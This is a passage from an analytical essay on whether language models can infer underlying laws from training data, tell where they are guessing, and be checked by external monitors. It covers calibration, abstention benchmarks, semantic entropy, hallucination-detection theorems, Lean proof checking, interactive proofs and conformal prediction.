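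The researchers also trained the model to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. In a larger version with thousands of simulated systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none resembled Newton's. It found the right law every time when applied to the predictions of a learner given the true masses, positions and velocities.

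The orbits lack some of the information needed to work out the force, but this does not explain the whole result. A light planet's path around its sun hardly depends on the planet's mass, although the force on it does, so no learner could work out the absolute force from the path alone. That may have made the search for a formula harder. But in the test on our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled each planet's forces to the same maximum, which removes its mass from the problem. They also repeated the search with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, whose paths do depend on both masses, and the formula was still wrong.

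The model's small size is a more serious limitation. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries*, a blog post otherwise sympathetic to the study, objects to calling the network a "foundation model" when the largest language models are about ten thousand times bigger. It says the researchers also put the data in prompts to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the post, these models predicted the orbits accurately but implied strange force laws, even though their training text must have included Newton's law many times. All three date from 2025, and the test shows only that they did not apply the law to a table of numbers without being told to.

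Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the transformer's failure to the way it received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so at the start of training the model represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than intervals at opposite ends of the solar system. It had to learn from the data which intervals were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues found that a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds in the trained model's representation of the intervals. With distances represented so poorly, the model could hardly work out a force that depends on them.

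More data helped, but in small simulations the amount needed grew slightly faster than the number of intervals. Liu and colleagues found that it worked better to supply the coordinates as ordinary numbers and add noise to the training examples so that small errors would not build up. They report that a transformer trained this way fits ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When they also restricted the transformer to the most recent positions, it developed representations of the force.

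The reason lies in how Newton's law works over short steps:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A model given a long stretch of the orbit can fit a curve and extend it, but a model given only the last two positions cannot fit an ellipse. It needs the acceleration due to gravity instead, as the formula shows.

This result clearly illustrates the premise that inductive bias settles what data leave open (premise 3). Models trained on the same orbits learned Kepler's account or Newton's, depending on how much of the past they had access to. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they wanted, and they restricted the model's memory because that law depends only on the immediate past. Their main test was also easier than the original, with one planet at a time and a sun of fixed mass. Someone studying an unknown phenomenon would not know which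 restriction to impose, and would need observations of something other than orbits to tell which of the resulting models was right.

### When the inference succeeds

Varied training data seem to matter a great deal. Random walks take the taxi along unlikely streets and away from its destination, so the model learns what happens there, even though people don't drive that way. The shortest routes contain no wrong turns. The amount of data may also have played a part, since the random walks contained 4.7 billion tokens and the shortest routes only 120 million. But a model trained on 1.7 billion tokens of nearly shortest routes did no better than the one trained on the shortest routes, even though it was as large as the random-walk model.

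Vafa and colleagues (2024) found the same result with the board game Othello. They tested two models, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games, by forcing both to continue from unexpected moves. The model trained on artificial games kept playing almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. This fits Pietsch's view that learning depends on varying the circumstances. It also suggests that a sample can accurately represent its source and still be a poor basis for inferring the rules behind it.

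A model may also fail to learn something that predicting the next token doesn't require. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues took a model that had learned to predict legal Othello moves and trained it further to draw the board. It often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. It had apparently learned as much about the board as its training task required. Vafa and colleagues also gave five kinds of network new tasks in which the answer depended only on the position of the discs. Compared with networks that started from scratch, four of the five trained on Othello were more likely to treat two move sequences leading to the same position alike. The transformer was not, and all five scored lower at telling different positions apart.

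A model that uses such a shortcut may still have learned the rest of the structure. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk model also grouped intersections with the same exits, but it could tell the members of each group apart. The grouping was useful because the model's next move was still legal when it confused two intersections with the same exits. They also followed a smaller model as it trained on random walks, and found that it learned which moves were legal before it could reliably distinguish individual intersections. A model that seems to have learned only a shortcut may therefore be partway to learning more of the structure.

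Studies by Berglund and co-authors (2023) and Treutlein and co-authors (2024), cited by Vafa and colleagues, also found that language models can infer facts that no single document states from information scattered through their training data, and use them in other tasks. An example would be working out the date of birth of the woman who turned 40 on the day of the first Moon landing. The small transformer that Reizinger and colleagues trained on strings of a's and b's also extended one rule to prompts that broke another, though in fewer than half of cases.

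None of these studies gives a success rate that one could apply to a commercial model's answers. Their sources have fixed rules and, except in the population surveys, the researchers controlled the training data. The researchers could identify the failures only because they already had the map, the law or the true probabilities, which a person asking a model a new question usually lacks.

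## Whether a model can tell where it is guessing

If a model could identify which of its answers the training data support, it could give those and withhold the rest, which would greatly weaken the case for an external monitor. The critics hold that it cannot identify them (premise 6).

A model may have three different abilities that help with guessing. Its probabilities may be calibrated, so that answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right nine times in ten. It may detect inputs unlike its training data (*out-of-distribution detection*). And it may *abstain*, or say "I don't know", when it has no good answer. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. A question about an obscure person's birthday looks just like questions about famous people, so a model that flags every unfamiliar input may still invent a date. Conversely, a model may detect that a sum is new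 to it but have no reason to decline it.

### Calibration without knowledge

Suppose it rains on 26 days out of 100. One forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on 20 of the days and a 10 per cent chance on the other 80. It rains on 18 of the first group and 8 of the second, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster, who gives a 26 per cent chance every day, is also perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

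A language model that gets 60 per cent of questions right and attaches 60 per cent confidence to every answer is calibrated, but its confidence gives no basis for choosing which answers to withhold. Abstaining well requires *discrimination*, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Discrimination can be useful even when calibration is bad. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time when it reports 99 per cent confidence, but only 30 per cent of the time when it reports 95 per cent, anyone who has measured this can discard the second group of answers.

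Kalai and colleagues give two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence has no calibration error. A model that is always right but always reports zero confidence never hallucinates, yet it has the largest possible calibration error.

### What the probabilities refer to

A language model's output probabilities can also estimate several different things, as Wagner and Abend explain in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* Take again the coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time:

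- If the model imitates text, its probability for "heads" should match how often writers continue the sentence that way. That may be more than 70 per cent, because people write "heads" more often than "tails".
- If the model reports on the world, the right figure is 70 per cent.
- If the model has to predict the next toss, the best response is always "heads", so a good predictor gives it a probability of 100 per cent.

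Text can differ greatly from the world it describes. Wagner and Abend cite research finding that models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention a banana's colour when it is yellow.

Asking the model to write down a probability avoids some of this confusion, because the number is then explicitly about the event. But the model has to work out a different distribution from that of its training text, and the numbers it writes for the possible outcomes may not add up to 100 per cent.

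### What post-training does to calibration

The best-known evidence on post-training is OpenAI's 2023 finding that GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good responses. OpenAI's charts compare the probabilities the model gave to options A, B, C and D with how often those options were right, before and after this training.

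A model can become less calibrated without losing information. Post-training moves the output probabilities away from imitating text, which was the goal of the first stage of training, because a reward for good responses favours putting all the probability on the best one. Developers usually add a term that limits how far the model moves from its earlier distribution.

The confidence that models report in their own answers has also been a poor guide to whether those answers are right. Kalai and colleagues note that most models had a calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, above 70 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. At the time, every model scored below 30 per cent. With so few right answers, a gap that large must mostly reflect high confidence in wrong ones. The test was designed to be hard for the best models, however, so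 the same models may be better calibrated on ordinary questions.

### Why models go on guessing

Kalai and colleagues think that models guess partly because developers choose and train them using tests that reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Some answer always has a p above zero, so abstaining never maximises the expected score.

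A random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays will get about three right and 997 wrong, and will rank above a model that abstains on all of them. Access to a search engine doesn't change this incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses another language model to mark responses out of 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair one that may contain factual errors, so an invented answer may still score higher than an honest refusal.

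The effect appears in two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Kalai and colleagues gave both models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning scoring and then with an instruction to make their best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
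| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it makes nearly four times as many errors. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate.

These figures also bear on premise 6. When GPT-5-mini could decline to answer, it was right on 43 per cent of the questions it answered. When it was told to guess, it answered a further 62 per cent of the test, which raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on only 9 per cent of the questions it had previously declined. It could therefore tell, to a useful degree, where it would be guessing, but its judgment was far from reliable, since more than half of the answers it chose to give were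 wrong.

### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The preprint's list of examples gives 2, which is a slip, because a penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two-thirds.) An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

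p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is above zero only if p is above 0.75.

| Probability of being right | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.0 | "I don't know" |
| 0.70 | −0.2 | "I don't know" |
| 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 0.80 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.95 | +0.8 | Answer |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some university entrance exams. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, and to do this in the main tests that developers already compete on. If the penalty is unstated, the scoring rule determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores best. If it is stated, one model can score best under every rule by adjusting how often it abstains.

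Stating the penalty for wrong answers also lets researchers measure a model's overconfidence from its behaviour, without asking it for a probability. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 under several scoring rules. The models generally abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them. Under the stated penalty of 3, answering was worthwhile only if a model was more than 75 per cent likely to be right, but less than 75 per cent of the answers each model gave were right.

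The test no longer rewarded guessing, so such a reward cannot be the immediate cause of these results. Earlier training may have made guessing a habit that an instruction only partly overrides, or the models may have been unable to tell which of their answers were weak. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also differs from ordinary use, where people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. Without one, a model has to judge for itself that a mistake about the safe load of a lift is worse than one about an acronym.

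### Comparing repeated answers

Another way to find guesses is to ask the same question several times. A model that has no information about a birthday will tend to give a different date each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's.

Comparing the wording isn't enough, because "18 March" and "the eighteenth of March" are the same answer. *Semantic entropy* therefore groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups:

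semantic entropy = −Σ (share of answers in group) × log₂(share of answers in group)

If ten answers give the same date in ten different wordings, the semantic entropy is 0 bits, while counting each wording as a separate answer would give 3.3 bits. If six of the ten answers give one date, two give a second and two give a third, the semantic entropy is about 1.4 bits. A developer can have the system abstain when the semantic entropy is above a chosen limit.

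Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method related to this one on the four models above, without stating a scoring rule. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below were calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so they may be off by about a point.

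| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models, but it also lowered their share of right answers by 7 to 13 points. It removed only a third of Opus 4.5's errors, perhaps because that model had already declined to answer about a third of the questions and repeated most of its remaining mistakes.

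More samples would catch some of the errors that got through. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90 per cent of the time, two samples will both contain it 81 per cent of the time, but ten samples will all contain it only 35 per cent of the time. No number of samples will catch an error that the model makes every time. The model may make such an error because it has learned a misconception that many websites repeat, or because it is badly suited to the task, as some models are to counting letters.

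Agreement can mislead even when the model is an ideal predictor of its source. In Corielli's example of a source with two hidden states, the predictor gives a 95 per cent probability to the next symbol alternating when the source is really tossing a coin. About 19 in 20 samples would agree with one another, because they all come from the same mistaken view of the situation. Repeated sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, and it adds no information about the world. (Programs trained on answers that people have labelled right or wrong can catch some consistent errors, but the labels come from outside the model.)

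### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A system could also use a detector to abstain whenever a question is unlike its training data. Since nobody can collect examples of everything unfamiliar, the detector usually has to learn from familiar inputs alone, which limits what it can guarantee.

One limit applies when the same input can come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar source. "How long do I have to appeal?" has the same wording whether the user lives in a country that the training text covers well or in one that it barely mentions. For any detector,

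share of familiar inputs flagged + share of unfamiliar inputs missed ≥ 1 − d

where d is the total variation distance between the two sources. The reason is that d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the sources give to any set of inputs, including the set the detector lets through. If d is 0.6, the two error rates must add up to at least 40 per cent, however much data the detector has.

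Detection is limited even if the two sources have no inputs in common. For any input missing from a finite sample, some possible source fits the sample and never produces that input. A detector that must catch every unfamiliar input, whatever the familiar source is, therefore has to flag everything outside its sample. It then flags familiar inputs at a rate equal to the missing mass. For long prompts this rate is close to 100 per cent, because people seldom type exactly the same long question twice. The learner in the integer game has the same difficulty when it sees only valid numbers and must decide whether −50 is valid.

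Detecting unfamiliar inputs becomes possible with further assumptions. If every unfamiliar input differs from every familiar one by at least some known distance, a detector can accept only inputs close enough to a training example, and it will succeed once the sample densely covers the familiar inputs. It can also succeed if there are only a few possible unfamiliar sources, each clearly different from the familiar one, or if it has examples of unfamiliar inputs. But someone has to choose the measure of distance, which raises Goodman's problem again.

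A seemingly simpler test, flagging any input to which the model gives a low probability, can fail badly. Consider 100 tosses of the coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 100 billion times as probable as any particular sequence of 70 heads and 30 tails. Yet a run of 100 heads almost never happens, and anyone who saw one would suspect a different coin, while the test would rank it as the least suspicious result.

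Ordinary words can also make up an unusual question. Kalai and colleagues give the example of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare in training text and which some models may answer wrongly. A detector might miss this question because its words are ordinary, or flag it even when the model can answer it correctly.

### Abstention in the models of 2026

Results from October 2026 separate how much a model knows from how it behaves when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions in business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reports three figures:

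- *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- *Hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which includes partial answers and refusals.
- *Net score* is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no deduction for refusing.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. The rest of this table is calculated from the published figures and rounded.

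| | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable answered more questions correctly, but it usually gave wrong answers to the rest. When Carbon gave a definite answer, it was right about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for Fable. Fable would be the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

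A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model can tell what it knows, because a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. In a September 2026 edition with an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Carbon's combination of a low rate and fairly high accuracy is much better evidence, and counts strongly against the claim that models cannot tell at all where they are guessing, at least for factual questions with a settled answer. The figures do not show how many of the declined questions Carbon would have answered correctly.

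The October results also seem to reflect real progress. In November 2025, the lowest hallucination rate was 28 per cent, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high (Artificial Analysis, 2025). TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57 per cent, but a net score of only 20, which implies it answered about 86 per cent of the remaining questions wrongly. In October, the lowest rate was 4 per cent, for Gemini 4 Argon. Its net score was below the top three, so its accuracy must have been under 50 per cent.

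Scores from these dates are not strictly comparable, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. Leaked questions probably don't explain the October scores. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between net scores on the public and private questions.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also lists the test as one of nine that make up the company's main ranking, so developers now lose points in that ranking when their models guess wrongly. Kalai and colleagues had asked for a more ambitious change, adding stated penalties for wrong guesses to existing tests.

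## What external monitors can add

The critics conclude that people should trust a language model only if an external monitor checks its output (conclusion 7). The benefit of a monitor depends mainly on what information it uses and whether it tends to make mistakes in the same cases as the model.

### Separate and independent monitors

Suppose a model states that a patient has blood group O. A hospital could check this by asking another model trained on the same text, or by looking at the patient's test result. Both checks are separate from the model, but only the test result is *informationally independent*, meaning it provides information absent from the model's training sample.

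If the training text would have been the same whether the patient's blood group was O or A, any program that works only from that text and the question will give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. The same is true of a vote among a hundred such programs.

A separate monitor with no extra information can still catch errors that don't come from gaps in the training data. For example, DeepSeek-R1 could have corrected DeepSeek-V3's count of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" even if both had the same training data. A second model may also recognise that nothing in the text supports a particular birthday, though it can't supply the right one.

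But different models make many of the same mistakes. Kim and co-authors (2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one collection of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If wrong answers to four-option questions were random, the figure would be about 33 per cent. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

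Databases and experts aren't always independent of the model. A website that copies birthdays from a model's answers will confirm the model's errors, and an expert who relies on the same web pages as the model may check answers carefully but adds little new information. A program that checks mathematical proofs is a borderline case, because its rules appear in textbooks that models have trained on, but applying them to a new proof gives a result that no training text contained.

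### The detection game

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether a program could learn to detect hallucinations from correct statements alone. They adapted the game Gold used to study language identification.

As in that game, an adversary picks a target language K from a countable collection and lists its strings. The adversary also picks the set G of all strings that a model can output. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. After each new string from K, the detector may check finitely many strings for membership in G. It must then output a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its verdicts are right from some step onward.

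Karbasi and colleagues prove that a collection allows a successful detector if and only if it allows identification in the limit. Detection is therefore impossible for many simple collections, including the one made up of Z (all the integers) and the sets Lᵢ of integers from −i upward.

For example, suppose the model can output every integer. It hallucinates if the target is any Lᵢ, but not if the target is Z. The adversary uses the same strategy as against identification, moving on to the next negative number each time the detector's verdict is "hallucinates". The detector must keep returning to that verdict, because the examples so far always fit some Lᵢ. Over the infinite sequence, the adversary lists every integer, so the target is Z, the model never hallucinates, and the detector has been wrong infinitely often.

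Identification makes detection possible because the detector can run the identification algorithm on the examples, and after finitely many steps the algorithm's guess is always K. At step t, the detector also checks the first t strings on a list of all possible strings, and its verdict is "hallucinates" if the model can output one that lies outside the current guess. Any erroneous string the model can output is on the list, so the detector will reach it.

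For example, suppose each candidate language consists of the multiples of one positive whole number, and the target is the even numbers. The detector can guess the multiples of the smallest number so far, which is right once 2 has appeared. It will clear a model that outputs only multiples of 4, and it will catch one that outputs multiples of 3 when it asks about the number 3. (Karbasi and colleagues use this collection as an example of one that has no detector. That seems to be a slip, because the smallest number in each language is a tell-tale, and their own theorem then guarantees a detector.)

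The other half of the proof turns a detector into an identification algorithm by treating each candidate language as if it were a model's output. At step t, the learner takes the first t candidates, discards any that lack one of the examples so far, and runs the detector on the rest. Its guess is the first candidate that the detector clears. There are only finitely many candidates before the target on the list, and each of them eventually drops out:

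- If a candidate lacks some string of the target, the adversary will eventually list that string, and the learner will discard the candidate.
- If a candidate contains the whole target and something more, it is a "model" that hallucinates, so the detector will eventually flag it.

The examples never rule out the target itself, and the detector eventually clears it permanently. From then on, the learner's guess is right.

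Generation is possible for every countable collection of languages because a generator can limit its output to a smaller language that contains only valid strings. A detector can't limit itself this way because it has to classify whatever the model outputs, including borderline strings.

### Adding labelled errors

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the adversary must list every possible string, valid or invalid, with a correct label. The detector gives the verdict "hallucinates" as soon as it finds that the model can output a string labelled invalid, and clears the model until then. An error-free model never triggers the verdict, and a model that can make errors eventually does, because every invalid string appears in the list at some point.

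This method doesn't use the list of candidate languages, so it relies entirely on the labels. Like Kalavasis and colleagues, Karbasi and colleagues see their theorem as support for training on human feedback. The same reservation applies, because a correct label for every string is a complete description of the language, and human raters never provide one. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong.

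*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies weaker feedback, in which a learner sees pairs of strings and knows only that exactly one string in each pair is valid. Suppose that all numbers are valid except one, and the pairs are {7, 2}, {7, 9} and {4, 7}. The invalid number must be in every pair, so it is 7. The learner can tolerate any finite number of wrong pairs by counting how many pairs each number is missing from. If it instead saw single numbers that were supposed to be valid, one mistake could defeat it, because an adversary could list every number and the learner could never tell which one was the mistake.

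In other collections, pairs are less informative than single examples. If the valid numbers are either all the even ones or all the odd ones, one valid example is enough to tell which. But the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on fit both possibilities, no matter how many the learner sees.

Li and colleagues also prove that an adversary who may keep inserting wrong pairs indefinitely, however rarely, can make any two candidates indistinguishable. Human raters also keep making mistakes, but they don't choose them to confuse the learner. If the mistakes are random, a majority vote over several judgements of the same item will usually correct them, but mistakes that most raters share are harder to remove.

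### From the theorem to practice

The detection game leaves out prompts, falsehoods in the training text, limits on computing power and statements that are only partly true. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications make detection easier, so a proof that detection is impossible in the game suggests that it is at least as hard in practice.

That is reasonable for the simplifications they list, but the game is also harder than practice because the detector has to decide whether the model can *ever* produce an error. A model with one erroneous string counts the same as a model that is usually wrong. Users mostly want to know how often a model errs, or whether one particular answer is right. Specialists who judge 1,000 randomly chosen answers can estimate an error rate without identifying any language. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying a relaxed version of the game, in which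 the detector decides only whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

The theorem shows that a detector trained only on correct text has the same difficulty as any other learner trained on that text, but not that automatic detection is hopeless. The specialists in the hospital avoid this difficulty because they can recognise wrong answers.

### Proof checking

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a while, but anyone given 89 and 97 can quickly multiply them to check. A monitor for answers like this can be far simpler than the model it checks.

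Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks that it does. The kernel doesn't learn from examples or estimate probabilities. Its result is the same whether a famous mathematician or an unreliable model wrote the proof.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that many of the proofs come with Lean versions and that more will follow. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about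 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on that paper. OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, although Infobae credits outside experts. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. A complete Lean proof can't contain this kind of sign error, because the faulty step would not follow from the ones before it.

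The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the manuscripts without Lean proofs, which were more than half of the total. The proportion without Lean proofs was much higher in Kevin Buzzard's field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts, thought seven were relevant, and found only one with a Lean proof.

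Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Those failures would help readers judge the unchecked manuscripts, since they are evidence of how reliable the model is. They don't affect confidence in a theorem with a complete Lean proof, because readers can rely on the proof check instead of the model's track record.

Producing a proof that a computer can check still takes effort. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 more to formalise and verify it. Most of the 17 hours presumably went on writing the proof in Lean, because checking a finished proof with Lean's kernel is usually much quicker than writing it.

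Lean's kernel confirms that a formal statement follows from the rules, but it can't confirm that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) raises this issue about an earlier OpenAI release. Suppose someone wants a theorem about all even numbers with a certain property, but a mistake in the Lean definition means that no number has the property. Almost any claim about such numbers then follows, and the kernel will accept a worthless proof.

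In that earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the same model wrote the arguments and their Lean versions. This doesn't weaken Lean's check of the individual steps, but a model that misunderstands a problem may repeat the mistake in the formal statement. Someone who understands the problem still has to read that statement. This is less work than checking the whole proof, because the statement is usually far shorter.

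### Interactive proofs

Most claims about data have no proof that Lean could check. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited resources questions a powerful but untrusted prover. The questions make a false claim very likely to fail, whatever the prover answers.

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, 2021) applies this idea to the claim that a rule is nearly the best in some class. The verifier can easily estimate one rule's error rate by counting its mistakes on a random sample, but showing that no other rule in the class would do much better is harder.

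A prover can sometimes save the verifier from having to test every rule. Suppose the cases are numbers, and each rule labels those above some cut-off "yes" and those below it "no". A company, acting as the prover, claims that every such rule has an error rate of at least 10 per cent. As evidence, it says that 10 per cent of all cases are numbers below 50 whose true label is "yes", and another 10 per cent are numbers above 50 whose true label is "no". Any cut-off of 50 or higher gets the first group wrong, and any cut-off of 50 or lower gets the second group wrong. The verifier therefore only has to estimate the frequencies of these two groups from its own sample.

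Goldwasser and co-authors prove that for one class built from many cut-offs, the number of examples needed for checking grows roughly as the square root of the number needed for learning. For another class, learning requires choosing cases and asking for their labels, while random examples are enough for checking. But they also describe a class for which checking takes nearly as many examples as learning.

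The square root is easiest to explain with a claim about a whole distribution. Suppose a prover claims that a million outcomes are equally probable, when in fact half of them never occur. A verifier makes 5,000 draws, which form about 12.5 million pairs. If the claim were true, about 12 or 13 pairs would match. Because only half the outcomes occur, the verifier can expect about 25 matches, enough to cast serious doubt on the claim. The sample contains at most 0.5 per cent of the million outcomes, so it cannot show which ones are missing.

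These methods need a sample from the source itself, so the verifier must have at least that much independent information. They certify average performance, which doesn't establish that any individual answer is right.

Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, address individual answers by training a model to output evidence that a verifier can check. One of their tasks is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose the numbers are 462 and 1,071, and the model answers 21. It can add that

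21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071

The verifier checks this sum and confirms that 21 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 must also divide the right side, and hence 21, so no common divisor can be larger. This reasoning holds for every pair of numbers and every model, so a model that does badly on most pairs will fail to prove many of its answers but can't get a wrong one accepted.

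The method depends on a verifier that reliably rejects wrong answers. Arithmetic is enough to check a proposed divisor, but no calculation can confirm a person's birthday without a record of the birth.

### Conformal prediction

A monitor may be useful even if it can't determine whether an answer is right. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and others began developing in the 1990s, turns a model's answers into lists that contain the right answer with a chosen probability.

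Suppose a clinic uses a model to send each patient's message to one of five departments. Staff sort 99 recent messages by hand, and the clinic records the probability the model gave to the right department for each one. The tenth lowest of these probabilities is 0.15. For each new message, the system then lists every department to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

| Model's probabilities for the five departments | Departments listed |
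|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.52, 0.31, 0.09, 0.05, 0.03 | 2 |
| 0.24, 0.21, 0.20, 0.18, 0.17 | 5 |

The list for a new message will contain the right department at least 90 per cent of the time. If the new message and the 99 old ones are ranked by the probability that the model gave to each message's right department, the new message is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. The list omits the right department only if the new message is among the ten lowest.

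The argument doesn't assume that the model is calibrated, or even good. A bad model's lists will still include the right answer 90 per cent of the time, but they will be long. If a model had no information about anyone's birthday, a list with a 90 per cent chance of including the right date would need about 329 dates.

The guarantee does assume that the 100 messages are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from an unchanging source satisfy this. If an epidemic changes what patients write about, later messages are not exchangeable with earlier ones, and the guarantee no longer holds.

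The 90 per cent figure is also an average over repetitions of the whole procedure. With only 99 sorted messages, the true rate for a particular clinic will usually be between 84 and 95 per cent. Like a test score, the overall rate can be high even if the procedure consistently fails on a small group of messages.

Open-ended text needs a different version of the method. A system can split an answer into separate claims, score each one and delete those that score below a cut-off. It sets the cut-off using answers that people have already checked. The remaining text may be short, but if the answers are exchangeable, it will be free of errors with the chosen probability.

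In both versions, the new information comes from the people who supplied the correct answers. Conformal prediction then extends their judgement to cases they haven't seen.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

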